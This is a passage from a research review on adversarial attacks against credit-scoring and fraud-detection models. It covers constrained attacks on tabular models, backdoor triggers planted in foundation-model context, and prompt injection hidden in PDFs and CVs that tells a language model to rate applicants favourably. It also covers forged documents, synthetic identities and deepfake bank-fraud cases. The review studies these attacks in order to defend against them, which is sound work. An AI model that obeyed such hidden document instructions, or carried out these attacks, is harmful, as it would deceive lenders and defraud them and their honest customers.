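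The evolutionary search starts with many random variations of one refused request. It scores them, discards the worse half, combines pairs of the survivors, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. Lower scores are better:

score = w₁ × (probability of refusal) + w₂ × (size of the change) + w₃ / (amount requested) + w₄ × (violation of the constraints)

The weights w₁ to w₄ set the priority of each term, and the researchers gave the constraints by far the largest weight. A candidate may violate a constraint early on, as long as its descendants come closer to satisfying it. An image attack that moves straight towards approval has no such way to return to a valid record. All four terms mattered. When the researchers removed the penalty for large changes, for example, the search found no valid records, apparently because it moved too far from the original request.

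Some of the successful requests were for trivial amounts, but the search found successful ones for overdrafts above 1,000 currency units from 8.45% of 4,000 refused requests. One refused request can lead to many solutions, so the search produced more than 13,000 usable records.

The researchers then added 4,000 of these records to the training data, labelled as requests to refuse, and retrained the model. When they ran the same search on 4,000 new requests, it failed every time. However, they didn't try a stronger search or report whether the retrained model refused more honest customers.

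The 8.45% does not measure a fraudster's chance of getting an overdraft. The search had access to all the features and constraints, and to the model's exact probability after every try, whereas a customer sees only whether a payment goes through. For each request it ran 10,000 rounds with 40 candidates, far more tries than any bank would allow. An insider or an intruder with a copy of the model could do all this, but someone who can also edit customers' records at a bank probably has simpler ways to steal money.

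### Building the constraints into the attack

After 2020, attacks got better at producing valid records. Simonetto and colleagues made gradient attacks usable on loan records by subtracting a penalty from the loss that the attack tries to increase:

L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

The penalty for a rule ω is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. After each step, the attack also repairs the record by recalculating any value that depends on others, like the debt ratio in the example. The tests used five neural networks and records from Lending Club, a US online lender. An earlier attack that relied on penalties had no effect on any of the five. The new attack cut one network's detection rate for bad loans from 68.3% to 0.2%, but another's fell only from 66.4% to 55.5%.

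In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed how much the assessment of a model can depend on this choice of method. They ran the same gradient attack in three ways. The first ignored the domain constraints, and software removed the invalid records afterwards. The second repaired the record after each step. The third also repaired the record but could change only mutable features, such as stated income, loan amount, purpose and term, and not credit bureau records.

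The main constraint in the Lending Club data is the standard formula for a monthly instalment:

instalment = P × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the attack reduces the loan to 9,500, the repair step changes the instalment to 315.54. An attack that ignores the formula will almost never produce the correct instalment.

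The table gives the average number of usable records, which are valid records that changed the decision of an undefended neural network. IEEE-CIS contains online card payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments.

| Version of the attack | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid records removed afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constraints built in | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
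| Constraints built in, only mutable features changed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A lender that tested its model only in the first way would find 3.7 usable records on the Lending Club data and might conclude the model was safe. An attacker who respected the constraints from the start would find more than 700 times as many under the same limit on the size of each change.

The attack on Lending Club did better when it could change only mutable features, the ones applicants control. With the constraints built in but all features open to change, it flipped about 2,830 decisions, but only 73% of those records were valid. Restricting it to mutable features left the number of flips almost unchanged and made every record valid. Evidently, the mutable features were enough to change the decision, and the attack had been breaking other rules by altering the rest.

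On the IEEE-CIS data the restriction had the opposite effect, cutting the number of usable records from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on features the attacker could not control. A lender could therefore test how much of a model's predictive power comes from figures the applicant supplies.

FraudBench's figure of 2,832.3 counts any change of decision, not just bad loans approved. Some of the changes to applications would not be dishonest, since a borrower can choose to ask for a smaller loan or a different term, and the new loan may be safer. On the other hand, the benchmark may underestimate the models' vulnerability, because it let the attack shift each processed value by at most 0.1. A shift that small can't turn a zero into the largest entry in its category, so the repair step restored the original category every time, and the attack could not misstate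 the purpose of a loan, for instance.

### Tree models and defences

Zeng and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, which works on tree models because it only needs to query the model. On the Lending Club data, it flipped about 290 of XGBoost's decisions, 2,797 of the neural network's, and 2,836 of those made by an ensemble that averaged XGBoost, the neural network and logistic regression.

FraudBench scored the models by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases in the data. On the IEEE-CIS data, XGBoost was the weakest of the three models when the attack ignored the constraints, with 0.037 against 0.109 for the neural network. After the researchers removed the invalid records, it was the strongest, with 0.548 against 0.432. But only about 3% of the records altered to fool XGBoost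 were valid, so the second ranking mostly reflects how rarely the attack produced valid records. FraudBench never ran the query attack with the constraints built in, which is the test most relevant to a lender using XGBoost.

The researchers tested the defences against the realistic version of the attack, which has constraints built in and changes only mutable features. The table gives PR-AUC scores.

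| | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Attack, adversarial training | 0.316 | 0.453 | 0.577 |
| Attack, extreme values clipped | 0.105 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Attack, ensemble of three models | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.093 |

About a fifth of the Lending Club loans were bad, so the undefended network's score of 0.105 is worse than random ranking. Adversarial training brought the score back to its level without an attack. Clipping extreme values did not help on these loans, which makes sense because a successful false application contains ordinary figures. The ensemble did badly on all three datasets but had the best score on a fourth, a set of card payments whose anonymised features have no domain constraints to enforce.

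Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kind of attack used in training. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks in peer-to-peer lending, where private investors fund the loans, don't fully capture which changes are feasible or what a lender verifies.

### Are foundation models for tables any safer?

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are a newer kind of model that predicts from tables without the usual training on a lender's own data. Developers train the model once, on a huge number of artificial tables. The lender then gives it a batch of past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and the model predicts the outcomes of new applications by comparing them with those loans.

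Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both, along with older models, on Lending Club data. They tried the gradient method with repairs first, then an evolutionary search where that failed. They could use only the search on tree models, so this study provides the constrained test on XGBoost that FraudBench lacks.

| Model | Bad loans caught, unaltered | Bad loans caught under attack |
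|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 2 | 59.7% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| STG, a neural network | 66.0% | 52.6% |

The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost. Some older neural networks did worse, and one caught almost no bad loans under attack. STG, which learns to rely on a limited set of features, was by far the most robust.

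These results assume an attacker who knows the model and its entire context. In the same study, the target model still caught 32.6% of bad loans when the attacker designed the false applications on another copy of TabPFN with different loans from the same source, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the target's context. An outsider who has to guess what a lender's past loans look like would presumably do even worse. But false applications designed on one particular neural network were as damaging to XGBoost and both foundation models as direct attacks, so a good substitute can make up for not having the target model.

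Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the model unchanged and replaces loans in the context with altered versions that keep their correct outcomes. With this defence, TabPFN caught 41.2% of bad loans under attack and TabICL caught 39.6%, with little effect on accuracy on unaltered applications. Both results are large improvements, but they are still well below those of the best older networks with adversarial training.

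A lender that uses such a model also has to protect the context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) ran a test on computer network traffic and hid a trigger in ten of 2,000 context records. When malicious records carried the same trigger, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of them as harmless and TabICL more than 99%. This is a poisoning attack, like the false repayment records in the previous section, but it takes effect without retraining. The test used an extreme, artificial trigger, so it is weak evidence of how well a credible set of false repayments would work.

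Nassiri and colleagues also compared their altered inputs with random changes of the same maximum size, a control that credit studies seldom report. With the largest changes on one set of traffic data, the designed inputs fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time and the random ones 26.1%. Some of an attack's apparent success can therefore come from the model's instability near its cut-off rather than from the attack's design.

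Some evidence also favours the newer models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, first unaltered and then with eight kinds of deliberate corruption. TabPFN had the higher average accuracy in all nine cases, although in one the difference was within the margin of error. Those corruptions differ from an applicant misstating an income, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

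### Do the attacks work on a live fraud detector?

Very few researchers have published tests on systems in daily use. In 2021, Cartella and colleagues altered fraudulent transactions to fool a substitute model, then submitted 44 of them to an unidentified production fraud detector. It gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the system's training data, which few outsiders would have.

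Newer laboratory studies report much higher success rates. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), Fok, Zeng and colleagues altered card payments to fool a logistic regression model, then tried 36 of them on a random forest, which accepted 34 (94%). But both models were trained on the same public data, in which 28 of the 30 features are anonymised mixtures of the original ones. The attack shifted each feature by 2.2. That is a trivial change to the payment amount, but nobody making a card payment can set the anonymised features directly.

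*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a model's decisions, not its scores, and reports success rates of 96% to 100% on eight credit card approval models. The paper's comparison doesn't count valid records separately, so these figures are more comparable to the 17% to 80% of the existing attacks on the overdraft model than to that model's 8.45%.

An outsider can at least infer the domain constraints from data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) presents a method for doing this, and its tests include loan processing. The model's other inputs are harder to discover. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) notes that card fraud detectors also use totals from the past activity of the card and the payment terminal, which a thief can't easily reconstruct. The thief also can't experiment safely, because every query is a real payment and a failed one may block the card.

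A loan applicant is in much the same position. Each query is an application in somebody's name, and a lender can notice that one person has sent five applications with five different incomes even if its model isn't robust.

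## Can applicants exploit text, documents and published scoring rules?

Besides misstating figures, applicants can influence a credit decision through the text and documents they supply, which they can shape to suit the lender's model. Some lenders analyse what borrowers write about themselves, and some use AI to read the payslips and bank statements that back up the figures.

### Rewording a loan description

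On peer-to-peer lending sites, borrowers often write a few sentences about why they want the money. *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning* found that even short texts significantly improved predictions of default. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) tested transformer networks on peer-to-peer lending data and found that small changes of wording could substantially alter a model's output, even when the meaning stayed the same.

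A text model turns words into numbers, and two sentences that mean the same to a reader can produce different numbers. An attacker can therefore look for a wording that lowers the predicted risk. In the formal definition, the set A of permitted inputs contains every description with the same meaning as the original. Fact-checking does not stop this attack, because the new wording contains no false statement.

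Unstable scores also hurt honest borrowers, who may pay too much interest because of an unlucky choice of words. According to Schwab and Kriebel, more robust models priced loans better, to everyone's benefit. Adversarial training provided this robustness without reducing predictive performance. They also found topic modelling, which represents a description by the subjects it covers instead of its exact words, more stable. Topic modelling may be less accurate, though, since deep learning beat topic models in almost all of the earlier study's comparisons.

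Applicants now often reword text without intending an attack. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, people were more willing to lend after ChatGPT rewrote borrowers' descriptions, and the benefit seemed to extend to borrowers at all credit levels. If everyone submits similar, polished prose, lenders will learn less from it about who is likely to repay.

### Instructions hidden in a document

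A language model receives its instructions and the document it assesses as one stretch of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. Grant applicants control the document the model reads, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, and so do loan applicants.

Staff may never see an instruction hidden in a PDF. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) explains that the page a PDF displays can differ from the text that software extracts from it. A loan officer might see an ordinary payslip, while the model also receives an instruction to rate the applicant as reliable. Job seekers already try this. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden instructions in many CVs, almost all of them telling the model to recommend the candidate.

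The available measurements come from tasks that resemble lending. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compared a language model's marks for school essays with and without an added instruction. The instruction raised marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by 16 points at most. In one paper-reviewing test in *LongPIBench* (2026), the share of reviews that met the attacker's goal rose from 3% to 100%. In a test on email summaries, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% to between 34% and 79%, depending on the style of the instruction.

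A careful lender would probably see lower figures, because the essay test used a simple prompt with no protection and the email test used a small open model. A hidden instruction is also risky for the applicant, because it is hard to explain innocently if somebody finds it.

Filters that examine only the extracted text can miss these attacks, because extraction discards the evidence that some of it was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a detector that also examines the file's structure. In 973 pairs of matching PDFs, it always gave the file with the hidden instruction the higher suspicion score, and it classified 95.9% of the files correctly. However, they generated all the files themselves and do not claim that the detector would work reliably on unfamiliar kinds of concealment.

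A lender can also limit what the model reads. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which audited language models as mortgage underwriters, gave the models only eight facts about each application, such as income, loan amount and debt ratio. An applicant can't put an instruction in a field that accepts only numbers. But if a language model copies the income from the payslip into the field, an attacker can target that step instead.

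### Fake payslips, statements and identity cards

Checking a stated income against a payslip helps only if the payslip is genuine. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, took 47 genuine payslips, tax forms, bank statements and similar documents and used AI to replace the holders' identities with three fictitious ones, leaving the amounts unchanged. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing reviewed the results without knowing about the changes. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to a real alteration.

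All 14 concerns involved mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers on one statement. The editing software had introduced the mismatches, and the researchers knowingly left them in.

| Mismatched identifiers | Files judged | Judgements that noticed a real alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

None of the three reviewers identified a fake by its appearance. They complained about the look of some pages, but the originals had the same features. A forger who kept the identifiers consistent might have done better, though the study did not test this. Three reviewers are too few to generalize to the whole profession, and the company behind the study, Scam.ai, sells document-fraud detection.

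The study also had no genuine files for comparison, so it can't show how often reviewers suspect honest applicants. Other evidence suggests this may be common. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people mistook genuine receipts and lists for synthetic ones in 51.3% of cases, often because of creases or warped paper.

Software has trouble with documents too. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on documents. The best was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that the researchers trained on photographed documents averaged 85.3%. But on documents created electronically, it scored 65.6% against one AI editing program and 50.0% against another. That result is especially worrying for lenders because they receive many bank statements as electronic files.

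Detectors may catch up with particular generators. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on pictures from GPT-Image-2, whereas none of the nine detectors that Fu and colleagues tested exceeded 74.2% on documents from the same generator. The two tests used different pictures, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to progress.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* tested nine public models on photos of printed fake identity cards made with AI. GPT-5 accepted 37% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the genuine cards. If 100 of 10,000 applicants used such fakes, GPT-5 would stop 63 of them and turn away about 580 honest people. With thresholds strict enough to let through only 1% of the fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards. Commercial products may do better, because models trained on private industry data have clearly outperformed those trained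 on public data in competitions.

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) suggests that the danger of AI-forged identity documents may be overestimated. In its tests, public image generators imitated the surface of identity documents but not the details that a forensic examiner would check. This is less reassuring for a lender that sees only a photo than for a border officer who holds the card. For proof of income, a lender can avoid much of the problem by getting the record directly from the employer or bank.

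### Invented people with real credit histories

A synthetic identity is an invented person a fraudster creates from personal details, often a mix of real and false ones. According to the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1*, the use of Social Security numbers as primary identifiers and limited identity checks make this easier in the United States. The fraudster gets a little credit in the invented name, repays it on time and gradually qualifies for more. In the final step, which the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) calls "busting out", the fraudster borrows up to the limit and never repays.

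By then, every value in the credit file may be accurate as recorded. The account is three years old, and its holder has never missed a payment. The record satisfies every domain constraint, and adversarial training has no perturbation to learn from. PaymentsJournal's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in U.S. Payments* gives an older estimate that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants identified as potentially synthetic.

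Building a credit history for a synthetic identity takes time and money, but the final loan can cover the cost of many failed attempts. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) puts the average loss at $15,000 per case in 2016. If a fraudster spent a hypothetical $1,000 on each identity, one success in 15 would be enough to break even.

Estimates of total losses from synthetic identity fraud differ widely. The 2019 paper cites a loss of $6 billion to US lenders in 2016. Newer research by Datos Insights and Mitek, a company that sells identity checks, puts US unsecured credit losses at $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. The two estimates probably measure different things, so they don't show that losses fell after 2016. The Federal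 Reserve warns that inconsistent definitions and detection methods make this fraud hard to measure.

### Applicants who adapt to the rule

Even applicants who never lie respond to a lender's rules. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game in which the lender publishes a rule f and each applicant then picks the best response. In a slightly simplified form, an applicant with record x chooses the new record x′ that does the following:

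maximise over x′: b × [f(x′) = approve] − c(x, x′)

Here b is the value of approval, the bracketed term equals 1 if the lender approves and 0 if not, and c is the cost of changing the record. An applicant changes the record only if doing so costs less than approval is worth.

Suppose a loan is worth making to anyone with an original score of at least 600, and the lender sets its cut-off at 600. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 40 points to get approved, everyone with an original score of at least 560 reaches the cut-off. The lender then raises it to 640.

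| Original score | Cut-off of 600 | Cut-off of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | Refused | Refused |
| 570 | Approved after gaining 30 points | Refused |
| 610 | Approved without effort | Approved after gaining 30 points |
| 650 | Approved without effort | Approved without effort |

The lender again approves exactly the people it wants, but honest applicants with scores between 600 and 639 now need extra effort to get approved, even though they already met its standard. If their scores are evenly spread, that effort averages 20.5 points per person.

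Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use "social burden" to mean the average effort required of creditworthy applicants. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any accuracy a lender gains by guarding against gaming increases this burden. The burden can also fall unevenly. If each point takes poorer applicants twice as much effort, approval is worth raising their scores by only 20 points, so those with original scores between 600 and 619 give up even though they would have repaid.

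The example assumes that everyone values approval equally, which is unrealistic for fraud. Someone who plans to keep the money gains far more from approval than someone who will repay it with interest. If fraudsters are willing to raise their scores by up to 150 points, moving the cut-off from 600 to 640 stops only those with original scores between 450 and 489. A higher cut-off can therefore burden many honest applicants while barely affecting determined fraudsters.

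Companies can also exploit published rules. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) designed false accounts to fool publicly known financial models. In about half the cases, a company could have doubled or tripled its reported earnings while lowering its fraud score by 15%.

### Do refusal reasons help attackers?

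US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal. The standard mortgage codes listed in *Hidden in the Reasons* include debt ratio, credit history, collateral and unverifiable information. Like counterfactual explanations, these reasons can guide dishonest applicants as well as honest ones. A forger refused for "unverifiable information" may learn that the documents need improving.

These codes reveal less than a counterfactual explanation. The code for debt ratio identifies the figure but not the value that would pass, while the explanations for Bob in the first section gave both. Knowing the reason also does little to help a fraudster if the lender gets the figure from a reliable outside source.

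Withholding the reasons for a refusal would give only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because details of a model can leak and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. A fraud ring can also compare the results of many applications, while an honest person with one refusal has only the lender's explanation. Giving reasons but verifying the figures they mention seems the better compromise.

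### When gaming makes a borrower safer

The conflict would be smaller if credit models relied on the causes of repayment. Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of schools that select pupils by the number of books at home, which is correlated with success. Parents could fill an attic with unread books, and the child would learn nothing. Milli and colleagues mention a similar case in lending, where people open credit lines just to improve their scores.

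Paying off debt may be different. In the first section's example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 had a 21% probability of default, and lowering the ratio to 0.35 reduced that probability to 14.8%. If debt causes default in the way the model assumes, an applicant who pays off that much becomes a safer borrower, and publishing the rule should benefit the lender. An applicant who falsely claims to have paid it off still has a 21% probability of default.

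A scoring model based on the causes of repayment can raise scores for real improvement, but it can't detect lies. Applicants may be tempted to misstate their income and debt, which are both plausible causes of repayment. Lenders would also struggle to identify the causes from past loans, because borrowers with little debt differ from others in many ways. The model also wouldn't stop someone with a synthetic identity who has made every payment so far and plans to stop after the next loan.

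## What have offenders done so far?

Criminals have repeatedly beaten banks' face checks, and police and courts have described some of the cases in detail. In most, a fraudster opens a new account in someone else's name. Others involve account takeover, in which the fraudster gets into an existing account. There are also recorded cases of loan fraud, but the known sums are small.

### One man and 47 bank accounts

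ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, lets customers open an account from a phone by submitting a photo of an identity document and a selfie. In 2025 a man used this service to open dozens of accounts in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports that some of the documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID when asked. The man blended his features with each victim's photo and submitted the result as the selfie, according to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a case study by Brightside, a company that sells security training.

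The blend worked like a morphed passport photo, except that the offender altered the new picture and left the one on the document unchanged. In the earlier example, the two people's embeddings lie 80 degrees apart and the match threshold is equivalent to about 66 degrees, so the impostor would only have to move 14 degrees towards the victim. With that much room for error, he doesn't need to know anything about the bank's model.

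The case shows that a blend can pass a bank's face match. Brightside notes that public reports don't establish whether he uploaded the pictures or injected them into the data stream, so the case provides little evidence of how well a good liveness check would have worked.

The scheme came to light when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. According to Brightside, the blend passed the automated match, but a human reviewer noticed the problem. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts.

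The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had controlled his computer remotely to produce the images. The court convicted him in June 2026 and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, excerpted in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than in the earlier trial report.

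He also has to pay the bank just over 13,000 euros, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is only about 280 euros per account, but the accounts were mainly a means of committing other crimes. Brightside says investigators linked them to fraud in which callers pose as bank staff and persuade people to move their money. None of these reports mentions a loan.

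### Forged identity cards in Hong Kong

Two groups in Hong Kong altered the photo on the identity card instead of the selfie. In April 2025 police announced the arrest of eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 lost cards to apply for accounts. According to *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), a newspaper report copied in the AI Incident Database, the group blended a member's face into the cardholder's photo in half of the successful applications and replaced the cardholder's photo with the member's in the other half. In both cases, the member then sent a selfie.

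A liveness check offers little protection against this, because the person taking the selfie can be real and present. Where the group simply replaced the photo, the matcher correctly found that both pictures showed the same person, but that person was not the one named on the card. The banks were comparing two pictures that the applicant had supplied. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces".

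An earlier group, whose arrest police announced in 2023, instead altered its members' faces to match the photos on stolen cards, according to Fox News. The table compares both groups with a third, whose members altered the cards rather than their faces.

| Announced | Accounts opened | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 54, number of applications not reported | Four of up to 90 loan applications granted, worth HK$200,000 |
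| April 2025 | 30 of 44 applications | HK$860,000 in loan applications and card purchases |
| October 2025 | 19 of 23 applications | About HK$220,000 in loan and card applications |

The October figures come from The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*. The syndicate applied to seven banks and payment platforms and also blended its members' faces with the photos on lost cards, as the South China Morning Post reported. The two 2025 groups together succeeded in 49 of 67 applications, or 73%. The typical success rate is probably lower, because a group whose first few applications fail may give up before the police hear of it.

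### Did anyone get a loan?

The clearest case of offenders obtaining credit is also the oldest. In 2023, Hong Kong police said they had for the first time caught fraudsters using face-swapping to borrow money, according to RTHK's *Police bust first deepfake-powered fraud case* (2023). The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group used cards stolen from at least eight people to apply to 20 banks and other lenders. The group supported its online applications with forged proofs of address and income, according to the South China Morning Post.

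Face-swapping may have contributed less than the headlines suggested. Fox News reports that at least 20 of the loan applications used AI, and that lenders approved one of them, for about $8,937. It mentions another 70 applications made with the stolen cards. If these figures are consistent with The Standard's, lenders approved one of the 20 applications with an AI-altered face (5%) and three of the other 70 (about 4%). These numbers are too small to compare the rates reliably, but they suggest that getting past the face check rarely secured the loan.

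The group could still have made money with a 4% success rate if each application cost almost nothing to make, because it received an average of about HK$2,200 (some $280) per application.

How much the 2025 groups borrowed is less clear. The card purchases in the April case imply that somebody issued credit cards, but the HK$860,000 also includes loans the group only applied for. The HK$220,000 in the October case is the amount applied for, although The Standard reports that the group obtained cards. None of the reports explains how the lenders assessed the applications. The forged proofs of income would have supported false figures on the form, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone searched for the figures most likely to get a credit model's approval.

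Moving dirty money seems to have been a bigger business than credit fraud. Police linked the October group to more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds, several hundred times the credit it applied for. But the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a reply to a question in the legislature in June 2026, says that this money went through "stooge accounts" and that police also arrested holders of those accounts. Much of the money may therefore have passed through accounts that real people had lent to the group, without the use of a false face.

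### Stand-in faces in Vietnam

Vietnamese banks require a face scan for every transfer of VND 10 million (about $380) or more. A criminal who controls someone else's account therefore needs the owner's face for each of these transfers, not just when the account is opened.

One gang hired people to open accounts in their own names and hand over a 30-second video of their face, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*. The gang then used AI versions of the faces to make transfers without the account holders' knowledge. Vietnamese police arrested 14 people in 2025 and said the group had laundered VND 1 trillion, or about $38 million. The case differs from an ordinary account takeover because the account holders had rented out their identities.

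In June 2026, police in Thanh Hoa province charged eight people over a larger trade in bank accounts. The suspects had collected and traded more than 1,000 accounts in about nine months, according to *Bài 1* (2026), an article in the Ho Chi Minh City police newspaper Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh. Their software blocked the phone's camera and sent the bank a stored portrait of the account holder, which is an injection attack. They sold or rented out accounts with the software, and buyers used them for gambling and money laundering.

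If a single still portrait was enough, the banks had a weak liveness check or none. The police account establishes that the group traded 1,000 accounts, but not that the software worked on all of them. VietNamNet's *Triệt phá đường dây gần 1.000 tài khoản* (2026) puts the number at nearly 1,000 and describes the group as trying to get past the face checks.

In the Vietnamese case closest to account takeover, a group in Hanoi sold devices for defeating banks' face checks. The group bought source code abroad and adapted it with AI, and buyers used the devices to steal more than VND 14 billion (about $540,000), according to Dân trí's *Nhóm tội phạm dùng AI tạo phần mềm "lách" sinh trắc học* (2026). The buyers may have used the devices to empty their victims' own accounts or to move money from other scams.

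### Have terrorists or wanted people done the same?

There seems to be no public case of a terrorist or wanted person defeating face recognition with a crafted input. The closest cases involve the morphed Slovenian passports, whose known users were migrants.

Wanted people are known to use false papers, genuine papers borrowed from a lookalike, and new names. Two of the suicide bombers who attacked the Stade de France in Paris in November 2015 had entered Greece as refugees with false Syrian passports. Daniela Klette, a former member of Germany's Red Army Faction, lived in Berlin under a false name until her arrest in February 2024. A few months earlier, a journalist had found recent pictures of her by running an old wanted photo through a public face search engine.

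Klette's false name protected her from searches for her real name, but her face could still be recognized. As more checks compare faces, people like her have more reason to try a disguise or a morph. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because when a wanted person gets past a camera, there is no alert to investigate.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that research on adversarial inputs has drifted away from what criminals do. Researchers design attacks that need mathematical knowledge of the model, while real attackers get past the same kinds of system with simple tricks. In one case study, they examined phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The criminals had used methods such as blurring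 or cropping a company's logo. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs and to the whole system around the model.

The bank cases support this. Police and prosecutors describe face swaps, pasted photos and stored portraits, and none mentions an attacker who calculated a perturbation. Police in Hong Kong seized phones and computers, so they had some chance of finding more advanced software. Brightside says the Amsterdam man studied his target by asking ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how someone might get around the checks.

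However, his blended selfies served the same purpose as an optimised input, which is to raise the similarity score against the victim's photo to the match threshold. They are adversarial inputs because he crafted them to make the matcher give a wrong answer that suited him. The pasted photos in Hong Kong are not adversarial inputs to the matcher, because the card and the selfie showed the same person and the matcher correctly matched them.

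The developers of the face-swap software had probably computed gradients as well. Developers commonly train face-swap networks to reduce a loss such as 1 − s(e(swap), e(v)), where v is a photo of the person being copied. This rewards the network for producing faces that a recognition model matches to that person. An offender who downloads the software benefits from that optimisation.

Besides costing less, a blend can fool both a bank employee and the software if the two faces are reasonably alike. An invisible perturbation changes the model's answer but leaves the selfie looking like the offender, so an employee who compared it with the identity document would see two different people. The Amsterdam scheme failed because the two faces in its blend were too different.

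The paper's title therefore describes these offenders accurately, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the research on optimised inputs. Criminals use simple methods as long as those methods work, and in Hong Kong simple methods worked in most of the account applications. The Hanoi group's use of AI to adapt foreign code suggests that more technical attacks are getting easier. If banks learn to reject ordinary face swaps, criminals will have more reason to use optimised ones.

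### How good is the record?

Almost everything known about these crimes comes from offenders who were caught, and large operations are easier to catch. Suppose each false account has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme. Someone who opens 47 accounts then has a 61% chance of exposure, while someone who opens three has a 6% chance. Many small frauds could therefore go unnoticed for every large one that reaches court.

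Hong Kong's official statistics don't show how often offenders use adversarial inputs. The Government's reply says that police keep no breakdown of the methods used in identity fraud. The monetary authority and the credit reference agencies keep no statistics on suspected identity theft that affects people's credit records. Banks have little reason to disclose that a false face passed their identity checks.

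Published details also vary. In the 2023 Hong Kong case, for example, The Standard reports 54 accounts, while Fox News mentions 20. Of the cases described here, only the Amsterdam one has a reported conviction. Accounts of the others rely mainly on what police said about suspects.

Incident databases inherit these weaknesses and can add their own. The OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam*, an entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", misreports the Thanh Hoa trade in accounts as the theft of more than 1,000 of them. A trend measured by counting database entries also partly reflects the amount of newspaper coverage.

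The remaining evidence comes from security companies. Brightside, which itself sells training, warns that most of the widely quoted numbers come from firms selling deepfake detection and that their methods are not directly comparable. Even an accurate count can mislead, because a vendor that doubles its customers will see roughly twice as many attacks without any one bank facing more of them.

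## Which technical defences hold up when tested?

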